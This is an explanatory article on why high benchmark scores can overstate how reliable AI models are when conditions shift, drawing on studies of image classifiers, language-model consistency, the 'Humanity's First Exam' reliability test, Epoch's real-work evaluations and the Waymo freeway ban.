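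This explanation doesn't fit the models' answers very well, however. The models could have said that the car might already be there, but Wunderlich found that they justified their wrong answers with the short distance, fuel and the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model changed its answer in 95% of the trials without instructions. That follow-up question hints at the right answer, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but neither result suggests that the models had interpreted the original question differently.

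The chatbot could ask what the user means, but two IBM researchers, Chris Hay and Marina Danilevsky, told IBM that people would soon tire of a chatbot that did so all the time. It could instead say in one sentence that the user should drive unless the car is already there. A test that accepts only "walk" or "drive" doesn't allow that answer.

The objection applies more strongly to some benchmarks than others. SimpleBench describes some of its items as trick questions. One BrainBench question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock with a boat that needs repairing. The listed answer is to sail, although a damaged boat may not be fit to sail. All eight models failed three other BrainBench questions on every run, which could mean a shared weakness or a doubtful answer key. *Humanity's First Exam* selects problems partly for how surprising a failure would be. Such questions can reveal real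 weaknesses, but they can't show how often users will encounter those weaknesses.

The objection applies less to CORE-100, because people checked both versions of every scenario. At least four of five raters had to agree on the right choice, and that choice had to change when the condition was removed. Raters could also answer "both", "depends" or "neither" if a question was unclear. The scenarios are still a little odd. Li and colleagues planned to require a naturalness rating of at least 4 out of 5, but lowered the minimum to 3 because no scenario that met the other criteria reached 4.

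Their list of rejected scenarios shows that the missing fact in a fair question must be common knowledge and reliably true. They dropped one scenario because it depended on a post office's rules for passport appointments, which most people don't know. They also rejected a question that assumed jewellery shops don't replace watch batteries, because many do, and another that assumed household bleach is no use in a swimming pool, because bleach is useful there.

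A fair question also needs a twin that has a different right answer but is otherwise similar. Of the 100 HOB twins that the researchers checked, only 4 were close enough to the original in length and wording. With the rest, a model's answer might change because of differences in length or wording. The question should also be new, or at least not famous. Danilevsky says that chatbots have learned the car-wash example from the web. A model that has memorised "drive" will get the original right but may give the same answer about the gift card.

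Finally, the grading notes must match the version of the question being graded. Li and colleagues removed the condition from some questions but left it in the grading notes. Using those notes, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the notes contained only the question and its correct answer, it made no mistakes.

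## Whether accuracy under shift rises with the benchmark score

In many of the studies described so far, better models failed less often. More accurate image classifiers, for example, were generally less easily misled by backgrounds. These results suggest an optimistic argument that developers can simply keep raising benchmark scores and don't need to address brittleness separately. The argument assumes that models with higher scores also do better when conditions change, that this holds for the changes that matter in use, and that the remaining shortfall shrinks as scores approach 100%.

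Some research supports this view. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to help models cope with new conditions. They found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best of these methods on all seven datasets. For language models, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that explicit efforts to measure robustness "may deserve reduced emphasis".

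### ImageNet tested again

The remade ImageNet test described earlier comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, ImageNet's main source, and had paid workers check them much as the original workers had. Every model did worse on the new photos, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the models' order hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

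new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model with 60% on the old test would get about 46% on the new one, a loss of 14 points, while a model with 80% would get about 69%, a loss of 11. The advantage of better models was larger on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, where each additional point on the old test predicted another 1.69 points on the new one. The best model lost 2.9 points there, while one of the weakest lost 12.5.

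Chance can't explain drops of this size, because a score on 10,000 photos has a margin of error of only about one point. Each extra point on the old photos came with more than one extra point on the new ones. This is evidence against a second explanation, that researchers might have inflated the old scores by choosing models on those photos for years. If that were the cause, the newest models should have gained little on the new photos, because they had benefited most from this selection. Recht and colleagues note that selection could still have inflated every score by the same amount.

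They think the new photos were probably harder for the models. To see how much the choice of photos matters, they made three test sets from the same pool, varying how many workers had to agree that a photo showed the object:

| Average share of workers who selected each photo | Average change from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photos, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points across them. Agreement among workers accounts for only part of the difficulty, since workers selected the original photos 71% of the time, close to the 73% for the hardest new set. People don't seem to have the same trouble as the models, since human accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about the same on the original images as on the new images that were hardest for the models.

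### Why the scores fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s. The chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

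accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse function, Φ⁻¹, puts accuracies on what statisticians call the probit scale, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, a classifier's accuracy on one test is a linear function of its accuracy on any other. If the new test is harder on average but equally varied, every classifier moves down by the same amount. A fall of 0.37 would have these effects:

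| Old test | New test | Points lost | Errors on the new test for each error on the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 15 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 68% | 12 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 97.5% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

As benchmark accuracy rises, the percentage points lost under shift shrink towards zero, but the ratio of the shifted error rate to the benchmark error rate grows. The real CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern. The best model's error rate rose from 1.6% on the benchmark to 4.5% after the shift, a factor of 2.8, while the weaker model's rose from 14.4% to 26.9%, a factor of 1.9. A better model makes fewer mistakes after a shift, but its benchmark score can understate its error rate by a larger factor.

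Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines in results from more than 3,000 models. R² measures how well a line fits, as the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that it accounts for:

| In-distribution test | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a remake | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | the remade ImageNet test | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
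| Camera-trap photos | photos from other cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.88 |
| Camera-trap photos | photos from other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with random noise | 0.44 |

Where the fit was close, very different models fell on the same line, including simple methods much older than neural networks. Training on more images from the same source moved a model up the same line. Training first on ImageNet sometimes did the same, but it produced a different line for the camera-trap photos.

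On some shifts, accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on shifted data. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in images of breast tissue, and the shifted test uses tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the spread, and altering the training images in various ways, a standard technique, only reduced it.

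Miller and colleagues also prove that a near-perfect linear relation appears in a simplified setting if the direction of the shift is independent of what the models have learned. The relation can fail if someone who knows the models chooses the direction. A shift that removes or reverses a shortcut can have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it, because it changes what some models rely on.

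### Effective robustness

Models that score higher on the original benchmark usually score higher on shifted tests too, so a rise in shifted accuracy doesn't show that a model has become more robust. Taori and colleagues compare one model that falls from 80% to 75% under shift with another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

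To separate the two effects, they fit a line to ordinary models and measure how far another model lies above it. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy x, the *effective robustness* of a model f is

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f).

If the line predicts 68% accuracy on the shifted test for a model that scores 80% on the benchmark, a model with that score that reaches 75% has seven percentage points of effective robustness. Any model on the line has zero effective robustness, even if its benchmark score is high.

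A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse. If a model on the ImageNet line scores 80% on the old photos and 69% on the new ones, replacing a random half of its answers with blind guesses among 1,000 categories lowers its accuracies to about 40% and 34%. On that line, a model with 40% on the old photos would get only 24% on the new ones, so the degraded model has ten points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, which in this example is a loss of 34 points.

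On one test of small changes between video frames, networks trained to resist deliberate attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But among the ResNet-50 networks, that training lowered shifted accuracy by an average of 8.5 points. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Three of the best examples had between 1.1 and 2.1 points of effective robustness, and one network trained on 300 million images had slightly less than zero.

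### CLIP and its training data

CLIP appeared to be a much larger exception. It lost about 6 points on the remade ImageNet test, while most ImageNet models lost 12 (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*). Its use of captions and phrases may explain the difference, but so may its 400 million training images or its different training objective.

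To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained one model on the photos with that text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same photos with ordinary labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy under shift, so captions alone gave no extra robustness.

The next experiment used 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models, and trained a classifier on them without a language model. The classifier learned first from the images alone, then from labels found by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, close to the CLIP-style model's 37.9% and 19.9%. Changing the phrases or the training objective didn't explain the robustness, and earlier work had ruled out the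 number of images, so the remaining explanation was which images CLIP had learned from.

CLIP's training images came from the web, so they may have included near copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed 8.3 million images that resembled a test set of sketches more closely than anything in ImageNet did. A CLIP model trained on the rest recognised 44.8% of the sketches, down from 50.2%. The line for ImageNet models predicted about 14%. Near copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

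But many other sketches remained in the training data, and a sketch of a cat may help a model to recognise a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a program to tell photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They used it to assemble training sets of 57 million images, and cleaned the test sets in the same way:

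| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| A random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A CLIP model trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on both. Much of CLIP's robustness to drawings therefore came from having trained on drawings, which are unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet. On shifted tests of photographs, the photo-only model had about as much effective robustness as one trained on the full web mixture, so training on varied photographs does help with new ones.

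Broader training data leave fewer conditions that a model wasn't trained on, but the benchmark score doesn't show whether the data were broad enough. The first two models in the table differ by less than a point on photographs but by 23 points on renditions.

### When a better score goes with worse accuracy

A shortcut can raise benchmark accuracy while lowering accuracy under shift. In the earlier calculation with cows and camels, the background rule beat the shape rule on the benchmark but lost to it once the backgrounds were shuffled. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the same effect with shortcuts of varying strength. The right answer depends on shape, but colour agrees with that answer in a share p of the training examples and 1 − p of the shifted ones. As p rose from 50% to 98%, an ordinarily trained model's accuracy approached 99%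 on the training data and fell to 14% on the shifted data. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both.

Including some contrary examples in training can prevent much of the loss of accuracy when a cue becomes misleading. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments with coloured digits in which models did badly when colour suggested the wrong label. Adding a training set in which colour was still a good cue did not solve the problem, but adding one with the colours reversed brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

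Many benchmarks show a rising line even though shortcuts can do this. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the reason is that most of those benchmarks don't test for shortcuts. A shifted test can expose reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, give one such condition: the link between cue and answer must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the shifted data. When a shift meets the conditions, the rising line disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues still find the line in most of the leading datasets they audited, and conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for measuring robustness to shortcuts.

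Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case similar to the surgeons' ink marks discussed earlier. Many of the X-rays used to train a detector of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing the model on X-rays of treated patients from a second hospital would not reveal that it relied on the tube, because those X-rays would show tubes too.

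The audit also weakens the case for ordinary training. According to Stanford HAI, it covered datasets from DomainBed, the collection Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. If the shortcuts still work in most of the shifted data there, a method that avoids them has little chance to do better than ordinary training.

The optimist can still reasonably reply that the satellite and camera-trap shifts come from real applications, so a rising line under those shifts is evidence that harmful reversals don't dominate in those applications. Salaudeen and colleagues show that such a line can't establish robustness to shortcuts, but they don't show how often shortcuts fail in use.

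A rising line can also hide a group of cases that get worse. In this invented example, the shifted test has two equally large groups:

| | Benchmark | Group A | Group B | Whole shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 54% | 86% | 70% |

The stronger model gains ten points overall but loses six on group A. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups like A and found some, occasionally making up more than half of the shifted test, in which models with higher benchmark scores did worse. The images within a group had recognisable content in common, which makes it less likely that the search, covering thousands of images, simply picked out those that weaker models got right by luck. Because the search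 was deliberate, its results show that the average can conceal a decline, but not that a typical group of users would experience one.

### Twenty-four versions of each question

The strongest evidence for optimism about language models comes from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, a team led from IBM Research. They tested nine models on 100 items from each of six datasets. The models averaged 97% on the easiest task, judging whether an IMDB film review was positive or negative, and 45% on the hardest, the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

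Each model answered every item in 24 versions, which combined

- two wordings of the instructions;
- two or four worked examples;
- no noise, altered spaces, or random characters before and after the prompt;
- two settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

A model counted as consistent on an item only if all 24 of its answers agreed, whether or not they were right. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and consistency rose by about 1.05 points for each one-point rise in accuracy.

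Some of this relation is unavoidable, since a model that always answers correctly must also be consistent. The researchers therefore compared the results with a chance baseline. If a model answers each of 24 versions correctly with probability 0.96, independently of the others, it gets all 24 right with probability 0.96²⁴, or about 0.38. On IMDB, the models' accuracies of 95% to 97% gave baselines of 33% to 54%, but their actual consistency was 81% to 94%.

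The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it treats every question as equally hard. A model with 96% accuracy on 100 questions, each asked in 24 versions, gives 96 wrong answers out of 2,400. It could be consistent on as few as four questions, if each wrong answer fell on a different question, or on all 100, if the wrong answers all fell on the same four. The actual results are much closer to the second case, so the models' errors were concentrated on a minority of reviews. Even so, between 6% and 19% of the reviews received at least one answer that disagreed with the others, on a task that the researchers regard as mastered.

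The 92.4% figure also reflects the tasks more than the models, because the variance includes the large differences in difficulty among the six datasets. Within one task, two models can have nearly the same accuracy but very different consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%.

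A model can even be consistent because it fails every time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also examined ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables that measures robustness by how much a model's score on an item varies between versions. Across ToRR's datasets, average performance and robustness had a correlation of 0.91. But on its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had both the highest robustness score, 63%, and the lowest accuracy, 4%.

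The researchers acknowledge two important limits. All nine models were open models, whose weights anyone can download, because testing commercial models would have cost too much. The edits were also light. For example, the paraphrase changed the instructions around a film review but not the review itself. The study didn't test deliberate attacks, changes of meaning, or tasks in which a model uses tools.

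### Mastered questions and marginal ones

Leading models can produce these results and still be sensitive to small changes, as when Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to typos and similar damage in *Brittlebench*. This can happen if a model has mastered some questions but answers others correctly only some of the time. Suppose it correctly answers 99.9% of the versions of a mastered question and 70% of the versions of one it hasn't mastered. It would then get 24 out of 24 versions right for 97.6% of the mastered questions, but for almost none of the others.

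| Benchmark | Mastered questions | Marginal questions | Accuracy | Right in all 24 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 10% | 97% | 88% |
| Hard | 50% | 50% | 85% | 49% |

The same model looks steady on one benchmark and brittle on the other. As it improves, marginal questions become mastered ones, and accuracy and consistency rise together. Researchers then usually move on to harder benchmarks, where some questions are marginal again. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make a similar point in objecting that most robustness studies use only difficult tasks. A single score is also a poor guide to mastery, since a model could reach 97% by answering every question correctly in 97% of its versions. It would then get all 24 versions of a question right only 48% of the time.

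Whether a model has mastered a question can also depend on how long it reasons. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra did not reliably solve simple mathematics problems that it solved consistently at its highest setting.

A model that answers a question correctly under light edits may still fail when the context changes. A typo or an added line of instructions doesn't change the task, but a change of context can remove a cue or change the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, solved nearly all the riddles described earlier but failed most of their plain versions. Testing it on 24 light edits of each riddle would not have revealed that weakness, even if its answers had been perfectly consistent.

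## Weighing a high average against failures under shift

When a model has an excellent benchmark score but a known weakness outside the benchmark, the decision to use it depends on how often the weak cases will come up and how serious a mistake on them would be. It also depends on how the results are summarized, because the same results can look very good in one summary and poor in another.

### Three summaries of the same results

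Suppose a program reads the total from scanned receipts. In a test of 1,000 receipts, 900 are printed and 100 are handwritten. The program reads 98% of the printed ones correctly and 70% of the handwritten ones. When its developers run the test four times, it reads the same 92% of receipts correctly in all four runs.

| Summary | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95.2% | How many mistakes will there be in a large batch with this mix? |
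| Worst-group accuracy | 70% | How good is the program on the kind of receipt it reads worst? |
| Success on every attempt | 92% | For how many receipts does the program give the right total each time? |

An office where a clerk checks every total needs the average to estimate how many corrections the clerk will make. A market trader whose suppliers all write receipts by hand should expect 70%. A company that pays expense claims automatically, with nobody checking, should care most about success on every attempt.

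Worst-group accuracy has a useful mathematical property. If group g makes up a share w_g of the cases and the model's accuracy on it is a_g, then

average accuracy = Σ w_g a_g.

The shares add up to 1, so the average cannot be lower than the smallest a_g. A buyer who knows the worst-group accuracy therefore knows the minimum average accuracy for any mix of those groups. That minimum is no longer guaranteed if a new kind of case appears or the model's accuracy within a group changes.

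The lowest group score also depends on how people define the groups. Splitting handwritten receipts into neat and messy ones could lower the minimum from 70% to 50% without any change in the program. Scores on small groups are also noisy, and taking the lowest of many noisy scores exaggerates the model's weakness. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 items per group, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 81.5% on average. A careful evaluator therefore chooses the groups before seeing the results and retests the worst one on new items.

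Reliability means succeeding on every one of several attempts at a task and its close variants. The share of questions a model answers correctly on every attempt is a partial measure of it. As with the film reviews, this share falls further below average accuracy when errors are spread out than when they fall on the same few questions. With n attempts per question and an average accuracy of a, the share must lie between 1 − n(1 − a) and a. For a model with 97% accuracy and four attempts per question, the limits are 88% and 97%. If errors occur at random, the share is 0.97⁴, or about 89%.

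Researchers use effective robustness to compare training methods and paired scoring to detect habitual answers. But someone choosing a model needs to know its accuracy in the conditions where it will be used, even if that accuracy is no better than the benchmark score would predict.

### Right once and right every time

The largest recent test of reliability on easy questions is *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026. It has 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four. One public prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

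Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that each family consists of a seed question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. A model passes a family only if it gives 16 correct answers, four to each prompt. The researchers ran every prompt six times, without web search or code.

The strict score, family pass⁴, measures how often a model succeeds every time, and the lenient score, family pass@4, measures whether it can succeed at least once. The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and 100% on the lenient score, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, at 92.4%. Faisal reports strict scores of 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

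The difference between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Even the weaker models nearly always succeeded at least once, so the lenient score barely differs between the best model and the worst.

Some drop between single attempts and whole families is unavoidable. A family requires 16 right answers, so with random errors and 97% accuracy per answer, a model would get about 61% of families right (0.97¹⁶). The top models' 85.8% is close to the 89% expected for four attempts, but that comparison is misleading because it counts too few answers.

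| | Right on a single attempt | Families passed if errors struck at random | Families actually passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Top five, taking 97% as typical | 97% | 61% | 85.8% |

The models passed many more families than they would have if their errors were random, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. The models answer the rest correctly every time. This helps users who can identify the tasks in that minority, because the models are more reliable on the others than the single-attempt score suggests.

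With 136 families, these scores are fairly rough. A score of 92.4% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the researchers calculated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole families at random. Drawing single prompts would have made the results look more certain than they are, because a model that fails one prompt in a family is more likely to fail the others.

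### A missing ability or an uneven one

A model that fails a question may lack the ability to answer it, or may have the ability but use it only some of the time. The top five models' perfect lenient scores are weak evidence for the second explanation, because a single success in several tries can be luck. Suppose a model can see that about four mugs have no steam and picks 3, 4 or 5 at random. It has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four tries, even though it can't count the mugs reliably. Luck is less likely to explain a success on the neon sign question, where the answer is five colours in the right order.

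GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores give stronger evidence. It lost 7.6% of its family score, equivalent to about ten families, but got only 2.2% of its single answers wrong. Even if all those wrong answers fell within ten families, it would have answered about 71% of the attempts there correctly, so on average it was usually right even in the families it failed.

In the researchers' analysis, 73% of wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception. Rojas reports that misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. The error rate per prompt was at least about twice as high for prompts with images as for those without, so the large share of visual errors isn't only due to images appearing in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%).

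Extra reasoning also helped far less with images than with text and symbols. On text, longer reasoning closes much of the gap, which fits well with the explanation that models use their ability unevenly. With images, the ability itself seems weak. A model that has misjudged where an object is gains little from reasoning carefully about the wrong position. It may still be right on some attempts, just as a person taking an eye test may read a blurred line correctly two times out of three.

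The difference affects whether a common remedy, asking the model several times and taking the majority answer, will help. If the model is right 71% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be right 85% of the time. But if it is right only 30% of the time and keeps making the same mistake, voting makes it worse, and the majority will be right only 16% of the time. In both cases, voting takes five times the compute.

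None of these percentages measure how often chatbots fail on everyday questions. The researchers deliberately kept a seed question only if at least one of five models made at least one error on it in four tries, so the pass rates would probably be higher on a random sample of simple questions. They tested candidate questions in May and June 2026 on two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Including only one OpenAI model may also have helped OpenAI's models a little, because questions they get wrong had fewer chances of being selected.

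People do less well on the exam than its name suggests. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top models scored 96% to 98%, even though the researchers chose questions that were hard for models and easy for people. If human errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's errors surely cluster too, so their real rate would be higher, but a person wouldn't necessarily pass every family either.

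Even small error rates matter when a program carries out many steps without supervision. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half after 23 steps. This assumes independent errors and no checking along the way. An agent that tests its work and corrects mistakes can do much better, while one that builds on an early mistake may do worse.

### Choosing between two models

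The trade-off between average performance and robustness is easiest to see with two invented models:

| | Usual cases | Shifted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 60% |
| Model B | 92% | 85% |

On a benchmark made up of usual cases, A leads by four points and would rank higher. If a share s of the cases in use are shifted, the two accuracies are

A: 96 − 36s

B: 92 − 7s

The two averages are equal when 29s = 4, so B has the higher average accuracy once shifted cases exceed about 14% of use. When 5% of cases are shifted, A averages 94.2% and B averages 91.7%. At 50%, A's average falls to 78% and B's to 88.5%.

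This treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a mistake on a shifted case costs c times as much as one on a usual case. B makes four more errors per hundred usual cases and 25 fewer per hundred shifted ones, so it costs less overall when

0.25cs > 0.04(1 − s), or s > 0.16/(c + 0.16).

| Cost of a mistake on a shifted case | B is the better choice when shifted cases exceed |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 24% |
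| The same | 14% |
| Five times as much | 3.1% |
| Ten times as much | 1.6% |

Often nobody knows s in advance. Average accuracy depends only on the expected value of s, because both formulas are linear. Suppose there is an 80% chance that shifted cases will make up 5% of use and a 20% chance that they will make up 60%. The expected share is 16%, so B is slightly better on average, even though A will probably be more accurate. Someone who needs to avoid a severe drop in accuracy has a further reason to choose B, because at a 60% share A's accuracy falls to 74.4% and B's only to 87.8%.

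A buyer may not have to choose one model for everything. If the buyer can recognise shifted cases as they arrive, A can handle the usual cases and B, or a person, can handle the others. This works well when the difference is visible, as with a handwritten receipt, but badly when the model fails because it doesn't detect anything unusual, as with a chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash.

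The calculation also treats the accuracies as known, but tests often contain few shifted cases, as with the cows off the grass. With 50 such cases, the 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. An error of that size would not erase B's lead on shifted cases here, but it would erase a lead of 5 points.

### Two models level on an index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and separately tests models on work its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that the two models were roughly level at the top of the index. On the staff tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

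In an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, using the requirements by which Epoch would judge a person's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average, and a task would be ready to automate at 100%. They warn that a model scoring 65% isn't necessarily 65% of the way there, because it may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

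A partial score can be worth little, because one mistake can make the conclusion wrong even when much of the work is competent. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Someone had to know enough about the experiment to notice the mistake, and that checking takes up part of the time automation was meant to save.

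Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that required judgement. This may explain the gap between index scores and performance at work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with answers that are easy to grade, so they include a smaller share of open-ended tasks than office work does.

An index can also hide differences between its parts. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. A software company that chose by overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

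Epoch's own tasks are also limited as evidence. The October round had 11 of them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a single task going from complete failure to complete success moves the average by 9 points, and a 17-point lead is equivalent to slightly less than two tasks. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing mastered tasks keeps a test informative but lowers its scores, so the average understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

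For Epoch, the result on its own tasks is still the better guide, because they come from the work it would hand over. Another organisation can't simply adopt Epoch's ranking, but it can copy the method by having an experienced person grade attempts at a dozen or so of its own typical tasks.

### Driverless cars and a closed freeway

The same conflict arises with Waymo's driverless taxis, whose mistakes can injure people. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. A week later, it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

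Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's calculation that its cars averaged 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

A rare weakness would have to be extreme to cancel an advantage that large. Suppose unusual closures make up 1% of the miles, human drivers crash equally often there and elsewhere, and Waymo's cars crash 82% less often than humans on the other 99%. The cars' crash rate at closures would have to be about 82 times the human rate for their overall rate to match that of human drivers.

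But California had to decide about freeways, not overall safety, and an average over all the roads Waymo uses doesn't settle that. The incident added nothing to the injury figures because nobody was hurt, but a car that tries to pass a police roadblock plainly has a fault that could hurt someone. A count of past injuries can miss a dangerous failure that hasn't hurt anyone yet, and a road worker in a closed lane faces that risk even if passengers are safer on average.

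The ban may also lead people who would have taken a driverless taxi on the freeway to travel with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars have close to their average safety advantage on freeways, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. The case for a short ban is stronger, because several cars failed in the same place and engineers may be able to find and fix the fault. California restricted only freeways, so it also kept whatever safety benefit the cars bring to city streets.

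### What the law and evaluators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. These systems must have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifetime. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and the article suggests backup plans as one way to achieve this. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in its instructions for use.

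Article 15 sets no minimum score and doesn't specify particular shifts. The word "appropriate" leaves room to weigh a system's purpose against what is technically possible, but it also lets a provider choose an average that makes the system look good. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. If model A were a high-risk system, its provider couldn't advertise 96% and leave out a known drop to 60%.

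As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, which have their own safety laws.

A related concern for evaluators is construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical methods to compare models. Four of the review's eight recommendations concern test design: benchmark makers should define the ability being tested, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose items that represent the task, and be open about the limits of reused data. The other four are to prepare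 for leaked test items, use statistics when comparing models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

Several of these would have exposed failures described earlier. Defining the ability being tested and choosing representative items would have raised questions about a pneumonia test in which a model could infer much of the answer from the hospital. Error analysis would show whether a vision model confuses cows with other animals or misses them only on beaches.

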